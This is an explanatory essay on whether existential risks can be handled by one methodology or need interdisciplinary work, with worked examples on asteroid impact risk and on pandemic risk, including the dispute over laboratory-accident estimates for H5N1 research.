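# Whether existential risks can be addressed with a single methodology or only through interdisciplinary work

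## The question, the argument and the terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers count asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among these risks, but they have little in common as events. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's orbit in advance. A pathogen spreads through human contact. A nuclear war would begin with a decision, or a mistake, by a small number of people. A catastrophe from advanced AI would involve systems that engineers are still developing.

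Researchers disagree about whether a single methodology can address all existential risks or whether several disciplines have to work on them together. A third possibility is that specialists in each risk could work separately.

Addressing a risk means both assessing it, by estimating how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and reducing it. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. Astronomers might give exact odds for an impact that nobody could prevent, and a government can store food against a disaster whose odds nobody knows. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, describes a scheme with three ways to reduce a risk. Prevention keeps the triggering event from happening, response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience helps people survive and recover if it does.

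### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are global and terminal, because the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

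The second half of that definition covers outcomes that people survive. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. As a contrasting case, Bostrom describes a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade, which he would call horrible but endurable, since humanity could recover from it.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale, whether or not recovery is possible. A famine that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, treat existential risks as an especially severe category of global catastrophic risks, which differs from the rest in the chance of recovery. Definitions of global catastrophic risk vary widely. Beard and Torres list several, from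 serious damage to human well-being on a global scale to the death of about a tenth of the world's population or comparable damage. The choice of definition affects what evidence researchers can use, because historians can study plagues and wars that came near the lower thresholds, but nobody has observed a human extinction.

Bostrom also tied risk to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because decision-makers could not then rule it out. On his view, an estimate of risk can rise or fall with the evidence even if the world stays the same.

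### How the field formed

Twentieth-century scientists who worried about human extinction mostly worried about one cause at a time, often one they knew from their own work. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. They describe three overlapping waves of research since that paper, none of which has replaced another. Two moral views shaped the first wave. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits, and total utilitarians hold that a world is better the more well-being it contains, so additional happy lives count in its favour.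 Anyone who accepts both views has a reason to put every event that could destroy a future with many happy, enhanced lives on the same list, whatever its cause. The size of the loss therefore unified the field, although nobody had found a common mechanism.

The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them reasoned that most people who will ever live will live in the future, so protecting the future should come first. They brought decision theory, surveys of experts and simplified models for estimating the probability of rare events. Their money also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and the Centre for Human Compatible AI (2016). Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's list of new organisations also includes the Global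 Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011) and groups in Kyoto and Freiburg.

In the third wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy shifted attention from the triggering event to the society it strikes. They ask why that society would break down and how the damage would reach it. One product of this wave is a 2018 classification of global catastrophic risks, whose six authors included an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a geneticist and a cosmologist. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, so they judge the first two as participants in the dispute. Other critics are harsher. According to Beard and Hobson (2024) in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp find the field's original approach elitist and methodologically limited.

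### Methods, methodologies and disciplines

A method is a procedure for getting an estimate or a remedy. A telescope survey, for example, is a method for finding asteroids, measuring their orbits and estimating their sizes. A methodology is a general approach to choosing methods, deciding what counts as evidence and judging the results. The decision theory of the second wave is a methodology in which researchers give every outcome a probability, revise that probability as evidence arrives, and prefer the action with the highest expected value (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability).

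The terms for collaboration are less settled. Bostrom calls the study of existential risk "interdisciplinary" early in his paper and "multidisciplinary" near the end, with no sign that he means different things. A literature review in the health sciences, *Multidisciplinarity, interdisciplinarity and transdisciplinarity in health research, services, education and policy* (2006), found that the terms were used loosely there too, and proposed a three-point scale of additive, interactive and holistic collaboration.

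In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study the same problem side by side, each with its own methods. Wayne State University's *Definitions*, a glossary of these terms, describes the disciplines as juxtaposed, with members who work separately and keep the same professional identities. For example, a report on nuclear war is multidisciplinary if a physicist writes the chapter on blast and a lawyer writes the chapter on treaties.

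Interdisciplinary work combines concepts, data or methods from several disciplines to produce a joint result. To estimate the famine after a nuclear war, for example, fire researchers calculate how much soot the fires would produce, climate modellers calculate how far the soot would lower temperatures, and crop scientists calculate how much of the harvest would be lost to the cooling. None of these groups could produce the final estimate alone. The US National Academies' report *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) defines the term similarly, and its definition includes research by a single person, so the term does not imply a large mixed team or a special institute.

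Transdisciplinary work is interdisciplinary work in which people outside research also take part. The famine estimate would become transdisciplinary if the officials who manage grain reserves helped choose the scenarios and decide what a usable answer would look like. The OECD's *Addressing societal challenges using transdisciplinary research* (2020) recommends much more of this work on complex problems, to complement traditional research rather than replace it. Usage differs here too, since the health review's definition has the natural, social and health sciences transcending their boundaries but doesn't mention people outside research.

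### The argument in five steps

The case for interdisciplinary work on existential risk usually runs together several claims that are worth separating.

1. The risks differ in their causes and in the evidence available about them.
2. No method works well for all of them.
3. So no single methodology suffices.
4. Handling even one risk takes several disciplines, or the risks interact, or funders have to compare them.
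5. So interdisciplinary work is necessary.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 depends on the word "well", because at least one method, asking an expert for a probability, applies to every risk but can give poor answers. The cosmologist Martin Rees did something like this in 2003, when he put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres credit his book with drawing attention to the subject but judge the number to be "of little scientific or academic value". Beard and Hobson introduce a survey of the methods researchers use to quantify these risks, and report its conclusion that none is perfect and that the field would gain from using more of them.

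Steps 1 and 2 are about methods, but step 3 slips into a claim about methodology. Whether it follows depends on which of two claims it denies. The strong claim is that a single method, such as astronomers' surveys or expert panels, could handle every risk on the list. Steps 1 and 2 are enough to refute this, but they don't refute the weak claim that one framework can cover all the risks while allowing many methods.

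Researchers have built several frameworks of this weaker sort. Beard and Torres describe the "etiological approach", which early researchers adopted from Cold War scientists. It involves identifying the cause, tracing the chain of events from cause to catastrophe, and looking for a link to break. The 2018 classification is instead based on three questions about any threat: which critical system it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. A virologist and an astronomer would both have to answer all three, but they would use different methods to do so.

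Bostrom's paper gives some support to the weak claim, though he stresses how varied the methodological problems are. He observes that humanity cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, because the first error would leave no chance to try again. He also argues that institutions and habits formed around ordinary disasters may fail against existential risks, and that markets may supply too little protection because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. These points apply to both pathogens and asteroids, so risks with different mechanisms can still be alike in ways that matter for how people study and manage them.

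The weak claim risks being empty. "Use whatever suits the risk at hand" allows every method and doesn't help anyone choose between them. To count as a methodology in the sense above, a framework has to settle some disagreements, such as how far a funder should trust an expert panel's guess about one risk when the estimate for another is based on a count of observed objects.

### From step 3 to step 5

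Even if step 3 is true on every reading, it does not follow that existential risks require interdisciplinary work. Four institutes, one for each risk, could have separate staff, journals and budgets. The asteroid institute would employ astronomers and spacecraft engineers, the pandemic institute would employ epidemiologists, and nobody at either would read what the others publish. This arrangement would use different methods for different risks, which is all that step 3 requires.

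Something like it already exists. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that established research communities work on particular global risks, and they call this expertise a vital resource. They want stronger connections between the communities, but their argument for combining disciplines is a version of step 4. It starts from the complexity of some of the risks, in particular slow-moving ones and chains of events that cascade into catastrophe. Bostrom called the subject "unavoidably interdisciplinary" without arguing for it, and a subject that covers many risks could deserve the label even if no single risk did.

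So the weight falls on step 4, which offers three separate reasons. They do not all support the same kind of collaboration.

The claim that a single risk needs several disciplines supports interdisciplinary work only where one discipline's result has to enter another's calculation, as in the famine estimate. If several disciplines are merely relevant to the risk, separate chapters in one report might be enough. If the claim is true, each programme must combine the disciplines itself, but the four institutes could still ignore one another's work.

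It is unclear how often this happens. Beard and Torres report an argument by Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, who distinguishes "epistemically neat" risks, where it is easy to say which disciplines should study them, from messy ones that need perspectives from "multiple wildly different disciplines". Examples of neat risks include asteroid impacts, pandemics and AI, while messy ones include soil erosion and overpopulation. If she is right, this reason is weakest for three of the four risks considered here. But these risks may be less neat than they seem, since the spread of a pathogen depends on how people behave as well as on its biology. A sensible default is the health review's conclusion that teams from several disciplines suit complex problems but are not necessary in every project.

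When risks interact, the specialists in each have to work together, or at least check one another's assumptions. A pandemic institute that assumes working hospitals and open trade routes will misjudge a pandemic that follows a nuclear war, and a nuclear institute that ignores disease among the survivors will misjudge the war's effects. Stronger interactions justify more joint work. If the interactions are weak, the institutes could exchange finished results once a year and lose little.

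The need to compare risks for funding partly supports the opposite view. A foundation with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on telescopes or vaccines, and it can't make that comparison from four reports in four different units. Effective altruists rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are, which is a single framework in the weak sense. Converting specialists' findings into those terms well takes some grasp of each field. But a few analysts at the foundation could do this while the astronomers and epidemiologists continued to work separately.

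## How asteroid risk is measured and reduced

Asteroid impact is the existential risk that a single specialist community has gone furthest in handling. Astronomers estimate how often objects of each size hit the Earth, then search for individual objects and calculate whether any will hit. If one is going to hit, engineers can try to push it off course, and officials can evacuate the area where it would land.

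### How often impacts happen

The oldest evidence comes from craters. Geologists count the craters on a surface of known age, infer the size of each impacting object from the size of its crater, and divide the count by the surface's age to get a rate. The count on Earth is incomplete because erosion has worn away many craters and the ocean floor preserves few.

Astronomers can also estimate impact risk from telescope surveys. They count near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's), correct for those they have probably missed, and multiply by the chance that a typical object hits the Earth in a given year. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) does this for objects more than 140 metres across. The team simulated five million of them and three hit the Earth, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ hits per object per year. For a real population of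 about 22,800, that is about 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or one every 11,000 years. With so few hits, the estimate is sensitive to chance, since two would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year and four 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. But the result is broadly similar to estimates going back to 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer objects.

Objects a few metres across are too faint for telescopes to detect unless they pass very close to Earth. Researchers study the smallest ones with cameras that film fireballs, the bright trails they leave as they burn up in the atmosphere. According to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025), objects between 10 centimetres and 10 metres across remain the least observed, though this gap hardly matters for existential risk.

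All this evidence goes into a size-frequency relation, a curve that shows how often objects of a given size arrive. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, gives return periods (average times between events) of about 100 years at 30 metres, 100,000 years at 300 metres and 10 million years at 3 kilometres. It also reproduces a curve of such intervals with an uncertainty of about a factor of two. Interpolating between the report's values for 30 and 300 metres gives roughly 10,000 years at 140 metres, which fits the simulation fairly well. Both estimates rely on telescope counts, so the agreement is not an independent check.

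### From a return period to a probability

A return period of 10 million years does not mean that the next impact is 10 million years away. If impacts happen at random and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

where τ is the return period and exp is the exponential function. To see why, split T into n short intervals. The chance of an impact in each is about T/(nτ), so the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − T/(nτ))ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−T/τ), and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one impact.

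For a 3-kilometre object and a period of one century, T/τ is 100/10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000, and P is almost exactly the same. Dividing T by τ does not work for small objects, because it would make a 30-metre impact certain in every century, whereas the formula gives a probability of 63 per cent.

| Diameter | Area of severe damage | Return period | Chance of at least one impact in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
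| About 30 m | A city | 100 years | 63% |
| About 300 m | A country | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| About 3 km | The whole world | 10 million years | 0.001% |

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes extrapolation from past frequencies as the simplest model-based method and notes that researchers have also applied it to supervolcanoes and nuclear wars. The method suits asteroids unusually well because their average rate of arrival barely changes from one century to the next, while we can't assume that the rate of wars is as steady.

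### What finding the objects changes

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is right for someone who knows nothing about individual asteroids, but astronomers have found most of the large ones. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) listed 874 known asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find. The survey's completeness, the share of the population already found, was about 95 per cent (874/924). *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives the same percentage in November 2026. Willis and colleagues report that none of the known ones poses a risk for the next century or more.

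Only the undiscovered asteroids still contribute to the risk. They make up 50/924 of the population, or 5.4 per cent, so the chance of a 3-kilometre impact this century falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1.8 million. This assumes that the missing asteroids are as likely to hit as the known ones, and that the completeness above 1 kilometre also holds at 3 kilometres. Bigger asteroids are easier to see, so the true chance is probably lower. But the missing ones may have unusual orbits. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) mentions an object 2 to 3 kilometres across, found only in 2009, that orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets.

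This work reduced the risk in Bostrom's sense, in which risk depends on what people know, without changing any asteroid's path. If astronomers had instead found a large asteroid on a collision course, the probability of an impact would have jumped towards 1, but people would probably have had decades to act.

The search is much less complete for smaller objects. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* says that about 40 per cent of objects between 140 metres and 1 kilometre have been found, and 10 per cent of those between 45 and 140 metres. NASA's August 2025 counts imply about 45 per cent for everything above 140 metres. At one impact every 11,000 years, the chance of an impact in that range is about 0.9 per cent per century. If none of the known objects were going to hit, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. Most of these impacts would devastate a region without threatening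 humanity.

### The changing odds for 2024 YR4

For a known asteroid, astronomers calculate the probability of impact from its own orbit instead of using the average rate. They measure its position against the background stars, fit an orbit to the measurements and project it forward. Because every measurement has some error, many slightly different orbits fit the data, and the asteroid's possible positions on a future date form a long, thin region. The impact probability is the share of these orbits in which the asteroid hits the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

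Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, from a station in Chile in late 2024. Early observations left a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to Particle.news' *Webb Data Rules Out Lunar Impact by Asteroid 2024 YR4*, the probability estimated by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory peaked at 3.1 per cent before further observations ruled out an impact with the Earth.

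The method should produce this rise and fall. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line that is 100 Earth-widths long and includes the Earth. The chance of impact is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. When later observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

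Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, but by spring 2025 it was too faint for almost every telescope. Astronomers recovered it with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was roughly 25 times too faint for ground-based telescopes to detect, judging by the magnitudes in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. The new data cut the uncertainty in its 2032 position by a factor of more than 30 and showed that it would miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 km, plus or minus 800 km. NASA (2026) gives a consistent distance of 21,200 km, measured from the Moon's surface, and attributes the new estimate to better precision, not a change of path. The team that made the observations also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon,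 New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

### Deflection and evacuation

Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid is the only deflection method that anyone has tested. NASA did this in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The pair suited the test because astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit from the ground and quickly detect a slight change.

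DART hit Dimorphos at more than 22,000 km per hour. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports. This was much more than scientists had predicted. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) puts the change in speed at about 2.7 millimetres per second.

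Such a small change in speed only helps if the asteroid is found long before it would hit Earth. On its own, a change of 2.7 millimetres per second would move an asteroid about 85 km a year from where it would have been. In an orbit around the Sun, the drift builds up roughly three times as fast, to about 250 km a year, because a change in speed along the orbit also changes how long each lap takes. At that rate, it would take around 25 years to shift the asteroid by one Earth radius. A heavier spacecraft or several impacts would reduce that time, while a larger asteroid would take longer to shift.

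The European Space Agency's (ESA) follow-up mission, Hera, reached the pair in late 2026. ESA scientists explain in IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) that one face of Dimorphos is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, and that the asteroid is tumbling. Hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair. Earlier in 2026, NASA announced that DART had also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, according to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*.

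Hera still has to measure the mass of Dimorphos. Until it does, scientists can't say exactly how much momentum the asteroid gained, and therefore how well the result would apply to other asteroids. Debris that flies backwards from an impact pushes the asteroid forwards, so the same spacecraft could move a solid rock and a loose pile of rubble by different amounts.

A successful test does not yet provide a working defence. The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity currently has no way to deflect the thousands of untracked asteroids that could destroy a city. Willis and colleagues say that designing, building and flying a mission takes up to several years. They write that a nuclear explosion a few hundred metres from the surface would vaporise some of the rock and give a larger push than a spacecraft of equal mass, and that it is the only deep-space method that could also break an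 asteroid up. They add that, with decades of warning, a spacecraft could fly alongside the asteroid and pull it gently off course by gravity.

If deflection fails or there is no time for it, the remaining option is evacuation. Officials may know the date of an impact long before they know the place, which astronomers can sometimes predict only days or weeks ahead. Willis and colleagues cite estimates that even a 60-metre object near a medium-sized US city would probably kill tens of thousands of people if residents did not evacuate.

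### Where the method breaks

Surveys can't catalogue long-period comets as they can asteroids, because these comets spend most of their time far beyond the planets and astronomers may see one only months or a few years before it arrives. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a comet impact at less than 1 per cent of the chance of an asteroid impact, but that comparison doesn't account for how much surveys have already reduced the asteroid risk. If comets added 1 per cent to the original risk of a 3-kilometre impact, their risk would be about 1 in 10 million per century, against 1 in 1.8 million from undiscovered asteroids. Comets would then make up about a sixth of the remaining risk, and their share could be higher for the largest impacts because they tend to be larger than asteroids. The philosopher Marks (2022) observes that planetary defence policy gives priority to the probability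 of an impact. A policy based only on probability would neglect comets, even though further asteroid surveys would do little to reduce the risk from them.

Small asteroids can also arrive without warning. In 2013 an undetected object about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. By July 2026, astronomers had discovered only 12 objects in space shortly before they hit Earth, according to ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026). This is a minor weakness for extinction-level impacts, because large asteroids are visible from much further away.

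The effects of a large impact on society are harder to predict. Physicists can estimate the blast, the heat and the size of any tsunami, and combine them with population maps to estimate how many people would be hurt. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that a 700-metre asteroid hitting north-west Africa would cause millions of immediate casualties. They expect knock-on effects to cause more casualties, but don't estimate how many. Boslough (2019) finds the same imbalance in cost-benefit analysis, where the costs of planetary defence are fairly easy to estimate but the losses it would prevent are not.

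To estimate the existential risk from asteroids, researchers have to multiply the probability of an impact by the chance that humanity would then go extinct or never recover. Willis and colleagues think a 10-kilometre object, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would cause human extinction if nobody had prepared. The outcome of a 3-kilometre impact is less clear. It would depend on how much food survivors could produce with less sunlight and on whether governments and trade kept working, which are questions outside an astronomer's expertise.

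### The impacts nobody could have observed

Records of past impacts are also biased, because people can only observe a history that allowed them to exist. If a large enough impact had prevented humans from evolving, nobody would be here to record it. Beard and colleagues call this observation selection effect the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose that impacts above a certain size happen once every 10 million years on average, and that any such impact in the past 50 million years would have wiped out humanity's ancestors. By the formula above, the chance of a 50-million-year gap is exp(−5), or less than 1 per cent. A geologist who found no such impact in that period would normally conclude that the true rate was lower. But anyone alive to look would find the same gap whatever the rate was, so in this case the gap is not evidence of a lower rate.

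Lunar craters help because an impact on the Moon would not have killed our ancestors. The Moon is exposed to much the same asteroids and comets as the Earth, and it has no rain or moving plates to erase the craters. Researchers can therefore estimate an impact rate from the Moon and scale it up for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity. If the lunar rate were much higher than the Earth's own record suggested, the difference might be due to selection or to erosion on Earth. Researchers can also check the rate against calculations from present-day orbits, which don't rely on the Earth's past. They have no comparable record for pandemics or nuclear wars.

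### How far specialists handled it alone

Specialists needed little outside help to search for asteroids, apart from money and a mandate. The US Congress gave NASA a measurable target of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across by 2008, and later a second target of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had nearly met the first target by 2009. It missed the second by a wide margin, and astronomers are still working towards it with the same methods.

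To plan a deflection, engineers need astronomers to calculate the asteroid's orbit and planetary scientists to predict how its surface will react. This work is interdisciplinary, but none of it requires knowledge of pathogens or AI, so it fits the model of separate institutes for separate risks.

Experts from outside astronomy became important when the work moved from finding asteroids to deciding what to do about them. Lawyers are needed if a deflection would use nuclear weapons, because treaties ban countries from placing them in orbit and from detonating them in space. Diplomats are needed because a failed deflection could move the impact point from one country to another. A United Nations committee set up the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which the Global Challenges Foundation describes as the way countries share warnings and plan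 deflections. The warning network's first threat notice was for the asteroid 2024 YR4, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Emergency planners, who rehearse impacts with astronomers, have to decide who should evacuate and when.

Planetary defence is the best case for specialist work, but it is strong evidence only for the parts specialists did alone. They were studying a single physical cause, with objects they could count and orbits they could calculate decades ahead. Their success gives little reason to think that specialists could manage a risk that lacks those advantages, or that astronomers alone could work out whether civilisation would survive a large impact.

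## How pandemic risk is measured and reduced

A pandemic can begin when a pathogen spreads to people from animals, escapes from a laboratory, or is released on purpose. Researchers have to estimate the probability of each from different evidence. For natural outbreaks, they have centuries of death records. For laboratory accidents, they combine incident reports with models of how an infection would spread. For deliberate release, they have a short list of attacks, most of which killed nobody. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens.

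### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

To estimate the chance of an epidemic larger than any on record, epidemiologists assume that death tolls follow a mathematical curve, fit the curve to past epidemics and extend it beyond the largest. They extrapolate because no recorded epidemic came close to killing everyone, and because they cannot count future pandemics the way astronomers can count asteroids that have not yet hit the Earth.

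A common choice is the power law:

P(deaths > x) = (x/x₀)^−α

Here x₀ is the smallest death toll to which the law applies, and P is the chance that an epidemic of at least that size kills more than x people. The exponent α sets how quickly this chance falls as x grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −α, so researchers can estimate the line's slope from ordinary epidemics and extend it to extreme ones.

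Suppose x₀ is 10,000 deaths. An epidemic 100,000 times as large would kill a billion people. If α is 0.5, the chance of exceeding that toll is 100,000^−0.5, or about 0.3 per cent. If α is 1, the chance is 0.001 per cent, about 300 times lower. When the death tolls are old and uncertain, researchers may struggle to estimate α precisely enough to choose between these answers.

Researchers may also choose the wrong probability distribution. Beard and colleagues mention a study of influenza pandemics that uses an exponential distribution, which makes very large events much rarer. Under it, the chance of an event more than 10 times the average size is about 1 in 22,000, and an event 100 times the average size is practically impossible.

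In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues fitted a curve to epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had ended many of them. They found 395 epidemics, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. For each epidemic they calculated an intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Their curve becomes a power law for large events, with an α of 0.71. In the example above, that value would give a chance of about 0.03 per cent.

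The curve gives only the chance that an epidemic becomes extreme once it has started. Calculating an annual probability also requires the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the period. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had a return period of 181 years at the rate around 1918, and 877 years at the rate between 2000 and 2019. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the return period would fall from 877 to 292 years.

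Marani and colleagues also applied the curve to COVID-19. They assumed that without lockdowns and other restrictions it would have killed eight times as many people, the highest ratio modellers had estimated for some countries. An epidemic that intense has a return period of 523 years, or a 17 per cent chance of happening in a 100-year lifetime.

These results are less settled than their precision suggests. Marani and colleagues originally estimated a return period of 400 years for an epidemic like that of 1918, and *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled that figure. The fit also assumes that plague, cholera and influenza all follow one curve, whose shape has stayed the same for four centuries. It describes epidemics that medicine did little to stop and that occurred before mass air travel.

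Extending the corrected curve to a pandemic that kills half of humanity in a year, almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, gives a return period of about 21,000 years. But no epidemic in the data came close to that intensity, and such a pandemic would still leave half of humanity alive.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives several reasons to doubt that a disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outpace the search for a cure. Evolution may also select against such a disease, since a pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. The infectious disease experts whom David Manheim interviewed at first doubted that a natural disease could kill even a billion people. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie also note that disease has wiped out a few species, mostly amphibians,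 and that the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98 per cent of their population after exposure to European diseases.

### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Around 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virologist Ron Fouchier led one of the teams, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. The researchers wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic, but critics feared the altered virus might escape and start one.

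Researchers have no agreed example of a pandemic that began with a laboratory accident. Some suspect an accident behind the influenza epidemic of 1977, though Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened. With no frequency to extrapolate, both sides multiplied two probabilities:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus × chance that the infection then spreads worldwide

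*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. US records showed 4 infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a 0.2 per cent chance of infection per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection would spread worldwide, so the chance of a pandemic was between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. The article estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which an erratum corrected to between 20 million and 1.6 billion (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015).

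In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in 2015 that these figures did not account for the precautions in his laboratory. His own estimate was between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per person-year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so the upper figure implies one escape every 33 billion years.

Converted to the same unit as Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, Fouchier's range is 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per laboratory-year for a laboratory with ten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is about 40 million times higher, which matches the gap of "over seven orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) that Beard and colleagues report.

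The table breaks down the gap by each change Fouchier made. The replies are from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none) | 4 | A record of zero does not prove a low rate |
| Count 10 people with access, not the average of 34 | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time in the laboratory |
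| Allow for sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Allow for vaccination of staff | 3 | The US infection rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The US infection rate already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Assume that vaccinated, treated staff shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, even if treatment is prompt |
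| Allow for quarantine | 100 | Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure |
| Assume that the virus spreads less well in people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

Together, the two 100-fold reductions account for more than half of the gap in orders of magnitude. Fouchier based the reduction for quarantine on how many people a worker would meet. A quarantined worker would meet at most one person outside the laboratory, while an adult ordinarily meets about 100 people in five days.

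Fouchier multiplied all these factors together, treating the safeguards as if they would fail independently. But one unnoticed infection would defeat several of them at once. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the risk at most tenfold, even if it works perfectly in the other nine cases. Drugs that staff take only after a known exposure would fail in the same cases.

Some accidents would also bypass a laboratory's defences, such as sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff, by exposing people in another laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff removed dangerous material from high containment. In two cases they wrongly believed it was not infectious, and in the third they did not know that a dangerous flu virus had contaminated it.

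The absence of viral infections in the US records is also weak evidence. The formula used for asteroid impacts gives about a 5 per cent chance of no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years even if the true rate were 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year. That rate is only slightly lower than the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier rejected.

Fouchier has a stronger case when he objects to applying an average from many laboratories and pathogens to a facility with unusual precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that a risk estimate should give some credit for those precautions, and leave impartial assessors to decide how much. There is little direct evidence on influenza. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports no infections among a small number of workers, and describes the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

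The research company Gryphon Scientific later made a more detailed assessment. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it estimated that accidents in this kind of research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. If every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier's estimate implies, there would have to be more than 600,000 of them to reach even the lower figure. The risk at a well-run laboratory could easily be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but Fouchier's figure is not credible.

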